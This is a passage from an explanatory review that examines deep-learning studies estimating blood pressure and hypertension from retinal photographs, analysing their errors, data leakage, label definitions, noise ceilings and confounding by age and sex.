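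Finally, they can average the predictions from a person's photographs, as Zhao and colleagues did. Suppose the errors for each eye have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg. If the errors in the two eyes were unrelated, averaging would reduce this to 15 × √(1/2), or about 10.6 mmHg. But both eyes share the person's age, genes and habits, so a network will often be wrong in the same direction for both. If the correlation between the errors is 0.8, averaging reduces the standard deviation only to 15 × √((1 + 0.8)/2), or about 14.2 mmHg.

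### Google's estimates of blood pressure

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues tested whether a network could predict several risk factors for heart disease from a photograph of the retina. The photographs came from UK Biobank and from EyePACS, an American service that screens people with diabetes for eye disease.

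The abstract reports 284,335 training patients, but most came from EyePACS, which had no blood pressure readings. The training data for blood pressure were 96,082 photographs of 48,101 people in UK Biobank. The test data came from another 12,026 people in the same cohort. Their average age was 57, about 90% were white, and their systolic pressure averaged 137 mmHg with a standard deviation of 18.

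Poplin and colleagues trained Inception-v3, a network with 22 million weights, to predict age, body mass index (BMI), systolic and diastolic blood pressure, and a measure of blood sugar at the same time. They trained ten such networks on the same data and averaged their outputs. As a baseline, they calculated the error from predicting the group's average for everyone.

| Quantity | MAE of the network | MAE of predicting the average | R² |
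|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure | 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg | 0.36 |
| Diastolic pressure | 6.42 mmHg | 7.83 mmHg | 0.32 |
| Age | 3.26 years | 7.06 years | 0.74 |
| BMI | 3.29 | 3.62 | 0.13 |

The network's mean absolute error (MAE) for systolic blood pressure was 22% smaller than the baseline's. The test included so many people that chance can't explain the difference, and the 95% confidence interval for the network's MAE was 11.18 to 11.51 mmHg. The photographs therefore contain information about blood pressure. The abstract gives an MAE of 11.23 mmHg, which is inside this interval but doesn't match the results table.

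It is less clear what information the network uses. The same network estimated age to within about three years, so recognising older eyes may explain much of its advantage over simply predicting the average blood pressure. Poplin and colleagues did not compare it with a model based on demographics alone.

Predicted systolic pressure rose with measured pressure up to about 150 mmHg and then levelled off. A person at 180 mmHg would therefore tend to get much the same estimate as a person at 150, so the estimates were least informative for the people who most need treatment. Poplin and colleagues do not explain the levelling off, but at least two reasons are plausible. Very high readings are rare, so the network had few examples to learn from. If the readings followed a bell curve, only about 4% of people would have been above 170 mmHg. A very high reading is also more likely than a moderate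 one to include a temporary rise, which would leave no trace in the vessels.

The team also made attention maps, which mark the parts of a photograph that most influence a prediction. Ophthalmologists examined 100 photographs for each predicted variable, without knowing which variable a map was for. The maps for systolic pressure highlighted the blood vessels, but the maps for age and smoking did too, so the highlighting doesn't show that the network was responding to pressure. The maps for diastolic pressure highlighted nothing specific, and sometimes only the circular edge of the picture. The maps came from smaller networks that the team trained separately, so they are only indirect evidence of how the main network worked.

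On a second test set of 999 people from EyePACS, the age error was 3.42 years, close to the UK Biobank figure. Poplin and colleagues took this agreement as a sign that their predictions would generalise. That inference is reasonable for age, but the blood pressure result had no external validation because the EyePACS test set had no pressure readings.

### Early classifiers on small datasets

Two Chinese teams published models in 2020 that classified people as having hypertension or not. They worked with far fewer photographs than Google had.

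Zhang and colleagues used 80% of their 1,222 photographs for training, 10% for tuning and 10%, only about 122 photographs, for testing. They reported an AUC of 0.766 and an accuracy of 68.8%. They did not report a confidence interval, but a standard formula gives roughly 0.68 to 0.85 for the AUC if half of the test photographs came from people with hypertension.

The division of the data is a bigger concern. Zhang and colleagues describe dividing the photographs at random, and mention no step to keep both of a person's eyes in the same set. Since 597 of the 625 people contributed both eyes, the training set would have included the person's other eye for about 95 of the 122 test photographs.

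Another result from the same paper suggests that something inflated the scores. The method identified people who drink alcohol with an AUC of 0.948 but identified sex with an AUC of only 0.704. Poplin and colleagues reached 0.97 for sex, so the retina shows sex clearly, and alcohol use is unlikely to show more clearly. Zhang and colleagues had evened up the groups in each comparison by adding altered copies of photographs from the smaller group. If they did this before dividing the data, near-duplicates would have ended up in both the training and test sets. Only about a quarter of the villagers drank, so that comparison would have needed many copies. The hypertension groups were probably closer in size, so any inflation from this source would have been smaller.

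Zhang and colleagues also give two definitions of hypertension. In their methods, they define it as a reading of at least 130/85 mmHg or treatment for hypertension, but their results table uses readings above 140/90 and doesn't mention treatment. Baharoon and colleagues, who built the Saudi model, quote the second definition. The villagers' average pressure was 133/84, so the choice of definition would have changed many of their labels.

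Dai, He and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the effect of hypertension on retinal microvasculature using deep learning*, asked how much of the signal is in the vessels alone. They used 2,012 photographs from patients at an eye hospital in Shenyang, 735 with hypertension and 684 without. They left out people with diabetes or eye diseases that affect the vessels. Software traced the vessels in each photograph and removed everything else. The team trained one small network on the tracings and another on the whole photographs.

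The AUC averaged 0.651 for the tracings and 0.607 for the whole photographs over five rounds, with a different fifth of the photographs used as the test set in each round. The AUC for whole photographs ranged from 0.56 to 0.65 between rounds, so the gap between the two averages is not large. Removing information may have helped because the dataset was small. Whole photographs differ in brightness and pigment, and 2,012 of them may be too few for a network to learn to ignore these differences.

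At the cut-off Dai and colleagues used, the network trained on tracings flagged 70% of the photographs from people with hypertension, but also 48% of those from people without it. Heat maps of the areas that influenced the network centred on points where vessels branch, and Dai and colleagues concluded that hypertension mainly alters branching.

Age could also explain the result. The patients with hypertension were 66.5 years old on average and the others 61.3. If ages in each group roughly follow a bell curve, age alone would separate the groups with an AUC of about 0.65, the same as the network achieved. The network may have been detecting the vessels of older people, and the heat maps can't distinguish this from an effect of blood pressure. Dai and colleagues also divided their data by photograph rather than by patient, so even 0.651 may be too high.

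### Foundation models against general-purpose models

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior*, compared RETFound, a foundation model for the eye, with DINOv2, a general-purpose model that Meta trained on 142 million ordinary images. They fine-tuned both on data from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and tested them again on UK Biobank.

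The general-purpose model was usually better at detecting eye diseases, while RETFound was better at predicting heart failure, heart attack and stroke over the next three years. Hou and colleagues did not test hypertension, but these three conditions are the closest to it in their comparison.

| AUC for onset within three years | RETFound, Moorfields | Best DINOv2 model, Moorfields | RETFound, UK Biobank |
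|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.796 | 0.771 | 0.674 |
| Heart attack | 0.732 | 0.711 | 0.594 |
| Stroke | 0.754 | 0.714 | 0.586 |

Learning from retinal images raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.04. RETFound's AUC fell by several times as much, 0.12 to 0.17, when it was tested on a different group of people.

In *FusionFM*, Zou, Goh and colleagues (2025) tested how well four foundation models for the eye predict hypertension: RETFound, VisionFM, RetiZero and DINORET. They froze each model, trained a small final stage on a Singapore cohort, and tested it externally on about 7,000 people with hypertension and 11,000 without it from UK Biobank. DINORET and RetiZero did best across diabetes and hypertension, and VisionFM did worst.

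That order does not follow the amount of retinal data used to pretrain each model. VisionFM was pretrained on 3.4 million eye images, RETFound on 1.6 million, RetiZero on about 340,000 and DINORET on about 200,000. DINORET was adapted from DINOv2, which was pretrained on ordinary pictures. Zou and colleagues kept the models frozen, so they compared only what the models had learned in pretraining, and full fine-tuning might change the order.

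The team also combined the models, using a small extra network to weight each one for a given photograph. This improved hypertension prediction modestly. But every model performed worse in UK Biobank than in Singapore, and Zou and colleagues identify predicting hypertension in external cohorts as their hardest problem.

A larger system, Reti-Pioneer, followed in 2026. The Ophthalmologist's *Multidisease Detection from Fundus Imaging* (2026) reports that it reached an AUC of 0.740 for hypertension, compared with 0.833 for type 2 diabetes. Its Chinese developers combined several pretrained foundation models. The review *Endocrinology concepts for diabetic retinopathy care* reports that they trained the system on more than 107,000 retinal images. Reti-Pioneer also uses basic clinical data about each person, and facts such as age predict hypertension on their own, so the 0.740 overstates what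 the photograph contributes.

### Two studies in the news in 2026

Two university announcements in 2026 described AI that could read blood pressure or hypertension from the eye. The research behind them supports much narrower claims.

The first was the University of Florida's *Retinal photographs can help predict Alzheimer's disease risk factors* (2026), published in June. The university said that the model accurately predicted blood pressure, but gave no figure for its accuracy. In the study itself, *Prediction of Alzheimer's Disease Risk Factors from Retinal Images via Deep Learning*, Leem, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 62,876 photographs of 44,501 people in UK Biobank to predict 12 factors linked to Alzheimer's disease, including systolic and diastolic pressure.

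Leem and colleagues summarise the accuracy for six continuous factors as a range of R² from −0.03 to 0.76. Two of the factors were blood pressure measures, and the other four were age, age at leaving education, BMI and a measure of blood sugar. The 0.76 is probably for age, for which Poplin and colleagues had found an R² of 0.74 in the same cohort. The −0.03 means that the predictions for at least one factor were slightly worse than predicting the average. Blood pressure could fall anywhere in the range, so the range does not show an improvement on the R² of 0.36 from 2017.

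Leem and colleagues also compared their networks with models that used measurements of the retina's structure, similar to the vessel measures in cohort studies. The networks outperformed most of these models, which suggests that a network can extract more information from a photograph than standard measurements do, at least for some of these risk factors.

The second announcement, Skoltech's *Fundus images predict risk of hypertension and other systemic diseases* (2026), appeared in August. It described the model that Vasilev and colleagues had built for 15 conditions and reported an AUC of 0.997. That was the model's score for cataract, which clouds the whole photograph. The average over all the conditions was 0.976, from the test in which photographs of the same person could appear in both the training and test data.

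The model predicts hypertensive retinopathy, which most people with hypertension do not have, rather than hypertension itself. Vasilev and colleagues used the label only for people with confirmed hypertension whose photographs already showed damage such as pinched vessels or bleeding.

Vasilev and colleagues' dataset contained 84 photographs with hypertensive retinopathy, 18 of them in the test set. For this condition, the model's AUC was 0.962 and its F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.94. After the team grouped photographs by person, the F1 score was between 0.32 and 0.42 for hypertensive retinopathy and the two other rare conditions of the whole body. The model was right in 64.7% of 68 cases from a clinic, none of which had hypertensive retinopathy. The team states these limits and describes the model as not ready for clinical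 use.

### How far the results have moved since 2018

The table sets out the studies side by side. The results are not directly comparable, because the groups of people and the labels differ.

| Study | People or photographs | Label | Camera | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | 48,101 people for training and 12,026 for testing, UK Biobank | Cuff reading | Topcon 3D OCT-1000 | Systolic MAE and R² | 11.35 mmHg; 0.36 |
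| Zhang and colleagues | 625 villagers, central China | Above 140/90, or at least 130/85 or treated | Canon CR-2 | AUC | 0.766 |
| Dai and colleagues | 1,419 eye-hospital patients, Shenyang | Above 140/90, or medication | Topcon TRC-NW300 | AUC | 0.651 for vessels alone; 0.607 for whole photographs |
| Zou and colleagues | Singapore cohort; about 18,000 people in UK Biobank for external testing | Hypertension | Topcon 3D OCT-1000 in UK Biobank | AUC | Lower in UK Biobank than in Singapore |
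| Reti-Pioneer, from The Ophthalmologist | More than 107,000 images | Hypertension | Not given | AUC, with clinical data | 0.740 |
| Leem and colleagues | 44,501 people, UK Biobank | Cuff reading and four other continuous factors | Topcon 3D OCT-1000 | R² | −0.03 to 0.76 across the six |
| Vasilev and colleagues | 84 photographs with the condition, out of 20,351 | Hypertensive retinopathy | Several, including Topcon and Zeiss | AUC | 0.962, photographs divided at random |

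More data and newer architectures don't seem to have improved the results much. For classifying hypertension, a small study reported an AUC of 0.766, which is probably too high. Six years later, a system that used nearly 90 times as many images, and also clinical data, reached 0.740. For predicting blood pressure in mmHg, the figures from Poplin and colleagues are still the most reliable in the table.

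Labelled data for blood pressure have hardly grown in these studies. Leem and colleagues used the same cohort as Poplin and colleagues, with slightly fewer people. The pretraining data, however, have grown from about a million ordinary pictures to 142 million, or to millions of eye images. More labelled photographs might not have helped much. When Hou and colleagues reduced their labelled data to as little as 10%, RETFound's accuracy at predicting heart disease and stroke stayed fairly stable.

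The gain from a newer architecture can be about the same size as the effect of a flaw in testing. Vasilev and colleagues' chosen network had a mean AUC of 0.976, compared with 0.933 for ResNet50, an older and widely used design. This is a gain of 0.043, but the chosen network's AUC fell by 0.042 once photographs of the same person were kept together.

Noise in the labels also limits how well any network can do. Systolic readings in UK Biobank had a standard deviation of about 18 mmHg. If a person's own readings vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, that variation accounts for about 30% of the variance. Even a network that predicted everyone's usual pressure exactly would then have an R² of only about 0.70. A better network can close the gap between 0.36 and 0.70 only if the photograph contains the missing information.

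## What an average error of 10 mmHg means

Some researchers argue that if a cuff can be wrong by 10 mmHg, a model that estimates blood pressure from retinal photographs with an average error of 10 mmHg is about as good as a cuff. Bressler, Dollberg and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Non-Contact Optical Blood Pressure Biometry* for a model they built from UK Biobank photographs. They posted the paper as a preprint in January 2025, and *BMJ Innovations* published it in 2026.

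### The model and the company behind it

The dataset held 105,564 photographs of 51,791 people. Bressler and colleagues excluded anyone with a record of taking blood pressure medication, because the drugs can lower a reading while the vessels still show the effects of years of high pressure. Software rejected about 14% of the photographs for poor quality. Of the rest, 80% went into training, 10% into tuning and 10% into testing. UK Biobank staff took two cuff readings at each visit, and the team used the second as the label to reduce the white-coat effect.

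The model's mean absolute error was 9.81 mmHg for systolic pressure and 6.00 mmHg for diastolic. Bressler and colleagues call the systolic error comparable to the variation in a person's cuff readings, which can differ by up to 10 mmHg. They also cite a meta-analysis that found an average gap of 8 mmHg between cuff readings and pressure measured inside the aorta. Talking during a measurement can add 10 mmHg, and a full bladder can add more. EMJ's summary for clinicians, *AI Retinal Imaging Enables Contactless Blood Pressure Biometry*, gives the same figures for the journal version and repeats the cuff comparison.

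Five of the eight authors on the preprint by Bressler and colleagues are affiliated with AEYE Health, a company that sells software for detecting diabetic retinopathy. The corresponding author, Zack Dvey-Aharon, is its chief executive and co-founder. These ties don't make the result wrong, but the company's publicity goes further than the paper. AEYE Health (2026) announced that the model had matched and even slightly surpassed the accuracy of cuff measurements. The study could not have shown this, because the team scored the model against the cuff and so counted every disagreement as the model's mistake. The announcement also describes a validation set of more than 100,000 images, but that is roughly the size of the whole dataset, and the test portion was about 9,000 images.

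### The error and the spread of pressures

An MAE has to be read against the spread of pressures in the group, and the paper's other figures allow this. The mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between predicted and measured pressure, was 165.13. Its square root is 12.9 mmHg. This is larger than the MAE because squaring gives more weight to big misses. R² was 0.36, so the squared errors amounted to 64% of the variance in the measured pressures, and that variance must have been:

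165.13 ÷ (1 − 0.36) ≈ 258

The square root of 258 is about 16 mmHg, which agrees with the standard deviation that Bressler and colleagues report. If readings roughly follow a bell curve, predicting the average for everyone gives an MAE of about 0.8 times the standard deviation, or 12.8 mmHg. Using the photograph therefore reduced the average error from 12.8 to 9.8 mmHg, or by 23%.

Google's 2017 model had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 11.35 mmHg, 22% lower than the error from guessing the average for everyone. Bressler and colleagues describe their model as a significant improvement because its MAE is 9.81 mmHg, but R² is 0.36 in both studies. They left out treated patients and used the second blood pressure reading, so readings varied less in their group and any method would make smaller errors. Reducing Google's MAE in proportion to the error from guessing the average gives about 10.0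 mmHg, so the narrower spread accounts for most of the apparent gain.

In an even more uniform group, with a standard deviation of 12 mmHg, guessing the group's average for everyone would give an MAE of 9.6 mmHg. That error is also "comparable to cuff variability", though the guess uses no photograph.

Two other teams estimated systolic pressure from UK Biobank photographs and did worse. *Blood Pressure Predicted From Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Retinal Images* (Squirrell, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied people with no earlier heart attack, stroke or similar event. *Vision transformer-based stratification of pre/diabetic and pre/hypertensive patients from retinal photographs* (Pushpanathan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) combined UK Biobank with a Singapore study. In the table, the errors from guessing the average are calculated from the spread of blood pressure, except for Google's,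 which Poplin and colleagues reported.

| Study | Spread of systolic pressure (SD) | MAE of guessing the average | MAE of the model | Reduction | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bressler and colleagues | 16 mmHg | 12.8 mmHg | 9.8 mmHg | 23% | 0.36 |
| Poplin and colleagues | 18 mmHg | 14.6 mmHg | 11.4 mmHg | 22% | 0.36 |
| Squirrell and colleagues | 18 mmHg | 14.5 mmHg | 12.4 mmHg | 15% | 0.21 |
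| Pushpanathan and colleagues | 20 mmHg | 15.8 mmHg | 14.1 mmHg | 11% | 0.19 |

Changing the network design seems to make little difference to the error. *The German National Cohort*, which describes the eye data of a large German study, reports systolic MAEs between 10.8 and 11.4 mmHg for seven designs trained on the same photographs.

The average error also doesn't show that errors tend to be larger for people whose blood pressure is far from the average. Training pushes a model's estimates toward the average when it is unsure, so they vary less than real pressures do. In the study by Squirrell and colleagues, the estimates had a standard deviation of 5.8 mmHg, against 18.4 for the measured pressures. If a well-calibrated model has an R² of 0.36, people measured at 40 mmHg above the average typically get estimates only about 14 mmHg above it (0.36 × 40). In the group that Bressler and colleagues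 studied, the average was 129 mmHg, so someone measured at 169 would typically get an estimate of about 143.

### The standard that cuffs have to meet

Manufacturers validate automatic cuffs under an international standard, ISO 81060-2. Trained observers take reference readings on at least 85 people, alternating with readings from the device. Across all pairs of readings, the average difference may be at most 5 mmHg and the standard deviation of the differences at most 8 mmHg.

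The limit on the average difference rules out devices that consistently read too high or too low. A model meets it almost automatically on people like those it was trained on, as would guessing the average blood pressure for everyone. The limit on the standard deviation is harder to meet, and the model's standard deviation of about 12.9 mmHg is well above the limit of 8. If its errors follow a bell curve, about one person in eight gets an estimate that is wrong by more than 20 mmHg, compared with about one in eighty for a cuff that only just passes and has no average bias.

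This comparison is slightly unfair to the model because Bressler and colleagues compared it with a single automatic reading, which has its own error. Squirrell and colleagues report that the two readings at a UK Biobank visit differed by 8.2 mmHg on average, and that the second was typically 5.6 mmHg lower. If the differences follow a bell curve, each reading has a random error of about 6 mmHg from one minute to the next. Subtracting the square of this error from the model's mean squared error (165 − 36 = 129) leaves a typical error of 11.4 mmHg, so the model would still fail.

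### Errors that average out and errors that persist

The comparison with cuff variability is weak mainly because the two kinds of error behave differently when someone repeats the measurement. Suppose a woman's usual systolic pressure is 150 mmHg and single cuff readings vary around it with a standard deviation of 10. The average of four readings on different days will typically be within 5 mmHg of 150, and the average of sixteen within 2.5.

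Suppose a patient was born with wide arterioles, and the model estimates her pressure at 138 mmHg. A photograph taken next week will show the same arterioles, so the model will again estimate about 138. A doctor who doubts a cuff reading can take another, but repeating the photograph gives little new information, and even averaging a hundred photographs would not help, because the error comes from her anatomy.

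Cuffs can have persistent errors too, as in white-coat hypertension, but home or ambulatory readings can correct those.

Repeated readings also need to be on different days, because readings taken minutes apart share whatever was unusual about that day. In *Reflection on modern methods*, Morgan, Cook and colleagues (2019) studied how well UK Biobank participants' measurements agreed between an initial and a repeat visit. Averaging the two readings from one visit raised the agreement only from about 0.63 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It would have risen to about 0.78 if the two readings had had unrelated errors.

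### The highest score a perfect model could reach

Each label is a single noisy blood pressure reading, so even a perfect model would have an R² below 1, a limit that Squirrell and colleagues call an intrinsic ceiling on performance. For the same reason, a model's errors measured against these readings overstate its errors in predicting people's usual blood pressure.

The ceiling can be calculated. Treat each reading as a person's usual pressure plus random noise. A perfect model predicts the usual pressure, so its squared errors add up to the variance of the noise, and the definition of R² gives:

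highest possible R² = variance of usual pressure ÷ (variance of usual pressure + variance of noise)

The ceiling on R² equals the correlation between blood pressure readings taken from the same people on two occasions, because the two readings share only the person's usual pressure. Researchers can measure this correlation.

About 20,000 UK Biobank participants returned for a repeat visit, on average 4.3 years after the first. Morgan and colleagues used their data to calculate correction factors for associations weakened by noise. The reciprocal of each factor is the correlation between repeats, which was 0.65 for the first systolic reading of a visit, 0.62 for the second and 0.67 for the average of the two. Blood pressure is typical in this respect, as *Exploring regression dilution bias using repeat measurements of 2858 variables* (Rutter, Millard and colleagues, 2023) found a median of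 0.64 across 529 measures from the same baseline visits.

Bressler and colleagues used the second reading, so the ceiling for their model's R² is about 0.62. The model's R² of 0.36 is more impressive against that ceiling, since it is about 58% of what any model could explain. The ceiling also allows a fairer comparison with the cuff. At a correlation of 0.62, the variance of 258 divides into about 160 for usual pressure and 98 for noise. Subtracting the noise from the model's mean squared error leaves 67, so its typical error about a person's usual pressure is √67, or 8.2 mmHg, compared with √98, or 9.9 mmHg, for one cuff reading.

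By this calculation, the model estimates usual pressure slightly better than a single cuff reading does. But the result depends heavily on the correlation. People's pressure really does change in four years, as they age, gain weight or start treatment. Morgan and colleagues warn that their factors may be too large for this reason, which would make the true ceiling higher than 0.62. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a correlation of 0.75, chosen only for illustration.

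| Typical error about usual systolic pressure | Correlation between repeats 0.62 | Correlation between repeats 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 8.2 mmHg | 10.0 mmHg |
| One cuff reading | 9.9 mmHg | 8.0 mmHg |
| Average of two readings on different days | 7.0 mmHg | 5.7 mmHg |
| Average of four readings on different days | 5.0 mmHg | 4.0 mmHg |

The groups also differ in that Morgan and colleagues included people on medication. This difference favours the model, because a narrower range of blood pressures lowers the highest possible score for the same amount of noise. At best, then, the model roughly equals one cuff reading. A second reading on another day does better than the model in both columns, and guidelines already recommend one before a diagnosis.

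### Testing the comparison with HbA1c

Bressler and colleagues also suggest that the model's estimate might reflect a person's blood pressure over months or years, which a cuff reading does not. They compare it with HbA1c, a blood test used in diabetes. HbA1c measures the share of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, that has sugar attached. Because red cells live for about four months, the test reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. Bressler and colleagues describe their suggestion as a hypothesis that needs further study.

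A measure of average blood pressure over time would be useful. *Ocular biomarkers* points out that hypertension has no equivalent of HbA1c, although blood pressure is as changeable as blood sugar. Agrawal and colleagues repeat this point in their review and suggest that estimates from images may be less sensitive to momentary noise and could complement cuff readings.

A direct test would use people who have a photograph, a few clinic readings and 24 hours of ambulatory monitoring. If the hypothesis is right, the model's estimate should predict the 24-hour average better than a clinic reading does, and adding it to several clinic readings and the person's age should improve the prediction. The test would be most informative in people with white-coat or masked hypertension, whose estimates should be closer to the 24-hour average than to the clinic reading. Because 24 hours is short compared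 with months or years, a further test could use home readings from the year before the photograph.

Doctors use HbA1c mainly to follow diabetes treatment. A retinal estimate of blood pressure could be used the same way only if it fell after successful treatment, and researchers would need to know how quickly. The ESPRIT trial found wider arterioles in intensively treated patients after about three years, which suggests that the retina responds. Bressler and colleagues excluded people on blood pressure medication, so they have no results for the patients whose long-term pressure doctors would most want to follow.

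A long-term measure should also give nearly the same result for two photographs of the same person. Bressler and colleagues partly checked this by altering photographs and comparing the new estimates with the originals. Rotating an image by five degrees changed the systolic estimate by an average of 1.7 mmHg. Shifting the image changed the estimate by 2.0 mmHg, rescaling by 2.9, changing the brightness by 7.5, and adding random speckle by 8.2. These last two changes are large, because the estimates of a well-calibrated model with an R² of 0.36 would have a standard deviation of only about 9.6 mmHg across the whole group (0.6 × 16). Real photographs also vary in brightness with the camera, the pupil and the clarity of the lens, though perhaps less than the altered ones did.

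Squirrell and colleagues tested indirectly whether the model's estimate reflects long-term pressure. If it does, it should predict heart attacks and strokes better than the cuff readings from one visit. They followed 51,778 people in UK Biobank, 3.4% of whom later had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. The correlation with these events was 0.067 for the model's estimate and 0.049 for the average of the two cuff readings (P = 0.008). Both correlations are very small, partly because the events were rare. All the researchers worked for Toku Eyes, which develops retinal AI and funded the study.

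Most of the advantage came from people on blood pressure medication. Among the 41,277 people listed as unmedicated, the correlations were 0.060 and 0.061. Among the 10,501 listed as medicated, people with lower cuff readings tended to have more events (−0.058), while the model's estimate was almost unrelated to events (−0.006). Tablets lower the reading but don't remove all the risk from earlier years of high blood pressure, so in a group of treated and untreated people, a cuff reading understates the risk of those on treatment. A doctor could correct for that by asking whether the patient takes tablets.

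The medication data are also clearly wrong, since they list no woman as taking tablets for blood pressure or cholesterol. UK Biobank stores men's and women's answers in separate fields, so the team may have used only the men's. If so, many treated women were counted as unmedicated, and the comparison between the medicated and unmedicated groups is unreliable.

### How the definition of hypertension changes the task

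Models that classify people as hypertensive or not have an additional problem, because researchers choose the definition of hypertension. Two teams defined it differently in UK Biobank. Pushpanathan and colleagues included anyone with a reading of at least 140/90 mmHg, a history of hypertension or treatment for it, which classed 56% of participants as hypertensive. Alloula, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *On Biases in a UK Biobank-based Retinal Image Classification Model*, used a threshold of 130/80 mmHg or medication for a model they audited for gaps between subgroups.

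Alloula and colleagues' results imply that about 74% of the people they studied had hypertension, though they report the share only by assessment centre, where it ranged from 69% to 80%. The model found 83 of every 100 people with hypertension and missed 17. Since 81% of its flags were correct, it also wrongly flagged about 19 people, for a total of about 36 mistakes. The model was wrong about 27% of everyone, so 36 mistakes correspond to about 135 people, 100 of whom had hypertension.

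The definition of hypertension determines which people the model has to tell apart. With a systolic threshold of 140 mmHg, many people are close to the threshold, because the average systolic pressure in the UK Biobank group that Pushpanathan and colleagues used was 139.7 mmHg. If pressures follow a bell curve with the reported standard deviation of 19.6 mmHg, a fifth of people are within 5 mmHg of the threshold. Lowering everyone's systolic reading by 5.6 mmHg, the typical drop between UK Biobank's two readings, would move about one person in nine below it.

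Nearly two thirds of the UK Biobank participants Pushpanathan and colleagues counted as hypertensive were untreated, so many of their labels depended on blood pressure readings from a single visit. The team also scored the same hypertension model on several comparisons, which shows how much its score depends on the groups being compared.

| Comparison, in the internal test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| Treated but still high, against no hypertension | 0.853 |
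| All hypertension, against no hypertension | 0.781 |
| Treated and controlled, against no hypertension | 0.740 |
| Treated but still high, against treated and controlled | 0.651 |

The model separated treated people with normal readings from people without hypertension fairly well. This separation might reflect lasting effects of past high blood pressure, as Bressler and colleagues would expect, or the older age of treated people. The model was much worse at detecting whether treatment was working, which a doctor following a patient would want to know.

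Accuracy, the share of people classified correctly, depends even more on the definition. Alloula and colleagues trained a model that classified 73% of people correctly. In a group where 74% of people have hypertension, calling everyone hypertensive would classify 74% correctly. The model did rank people better than chance, with an AUC of 0.71.

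## Controlled comparisons: how much of the signal is age and sex

Networks can predict age and sex very well from a photograph of the retina, although experienced ophthalmologists cannot reliably tell a man's retina from a woman's. Age and sex help to predict blood pressure, which rises with age and, among young adults, is higher in men. A network could therefore estimate a person's age and sex and output the typical pressure for that group, without detecting any effect of pressure on the eye. Google's 2017 study did not rule this out because it had no demographic baseline. Clinics already know a patient's age and sex, so a photograph is useful only if it adds information beyond them.

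### Confounders, mediators and proxies

A confounder influences two variables and so makes them vary together, even if neither affects the other. Age is a confounder here because the lens of the eye yellows with age, which tints photographs, and blood pressure also rises with age. Yellowish photographs therefore come from people with higher blood pressure on average.

A mediator is a step between a cause and its effect. High blood pressure narrows the arterioles, which changes the photograph, so narrowing mediates the effect of pressure on the photograph. A network that responds to narrowing is detecting an effect of pressure.

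A proxy is a quantity that stands in for another because the two correlate. If a network in effect estimates age and converts it into a blood pressure, age is its proxy for blood pressure. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, call age and sex "mediating factors" in this sense. They are not causal mediators, because blood pressure cannot change anyone's age or sex.

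A network that used only age and sex would give every 35-year-old woman the same estimate, so it would miss a woman of that age with a systolic pressure of 160 mmHg, the kind of patient it is most important to find in screening.

### Blood pressure in the Qatar Biobank

Gerrits and colleagues used photographs of 3,000 people from the Qatar Biobank, a long-term health study. Each person had four photographs, two of each eye, all taken with one type of camera at one site. The participants were 40.6 years old on average, much younger than those in UK Biobank, and their systolic pressure averaged 114 mmHg with a standard deviation of 15.6. They kept all of a person's photographs in the same portion of the data and averaged the network's four predictions for each person.

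The network had an MAE of 8.96 mmHg and an R² of 0.40 for systolic pressure, and an MAE of 6.84 mmHg and an R² of 0.24 for diastolic pressure. Guessing the average systolic pressure for everyone would give an MAE of about 12.4 mmHg, so the photographs reduced the error by about 28%.

The team then fitted a linear regression, a formula that adds a contribution from age to one from sex. The network had a higher R² than this baseline for both systolic and diastolic pressure, but the regression did better for most of the other measurements, including testosterone and body fat. The blood pressure result is good evidence that the photograph adds information beyond age and sex. However, the regression assumes that pressure rises equally fast with age in men and women, which it does not, and a more flexible baseline might have narrowed the gap.

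Gerrits and colleagues also divided the 600 people in the test set into age bands and scored the same network in each.

| Age band | People | Systolic R² | Diastolic R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 155 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 30 to 38 | 163 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 39 to 49 | 130 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 50 and over | 152 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Everyone | 600 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The systolic R² is lower in every band than in the whole group. R² falls in any group whose pressures vary less, even if the errors stay the same size, so the lower values don't by themselves show that age explains the difference. *Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (Bland and Altman, 2011) describes researchers who overlooked this effect. They found a strong correlation between waist size and body mass index in a group of patients, found weaker ones when they divided the patients by body mass index, and gave a medical interpretation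 of the difference.

We can estimate the size of the effect in Qatar. Suppose age accounts for a quarter of the variance in blood pressure across the whole group. Within a narrow age band, that quarter almost disappears, leaving about 75% of the original variance. A network with an overall R² of 0.40 has a mean squared error equal to 60% of the original variance. If its errors are just as large within the band, its R² there is about 1 − 60/75, or 0.20. The R² values of 0.23 to 0.30 for people under 50 are therefore about what we would expect if the network's errors were the same size at every age.

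The results within ten-year age bands also show that the network used more than age. Ages differ so little within a band that age could explain only one or two per cent of the variance. Sex could explain much more, and the network identified it almost perfectly in every band. If young men's blood pressure averages 10 mmHg higher than young women's, with a standard deviation of 11 mmHg within each sex (round figures, for illustration), sex alone gives an R² of about 0.17.

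Among people aged 50 and over, the age group in which hypertension is most common, R² falls to 0.04. This probably reflects larger errors, since systolic pressure usually varies more among older people, which should raise R². Two explanations are consistent with other studies: stiff arterioles respond less to pressure, and older people more often take tablets that lower the reading. Each age band is small, and an R² of 0.24 from 155 people is uncertain by about 0.12 in either direction, but the gap between 0.04 and the other bands is probably too wide to be due to chance alone.

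### Training on one sex at a time

Gerrits and colleagues trained new networks on women only and on men only to remove the influence of sex. A smaller training set lowers performance by itself, so they also trained a network on a random half of the data for comparison. The R² for systolic blood pressure was 0.44 for women, 0.19 for men and 0.29 for the random half.

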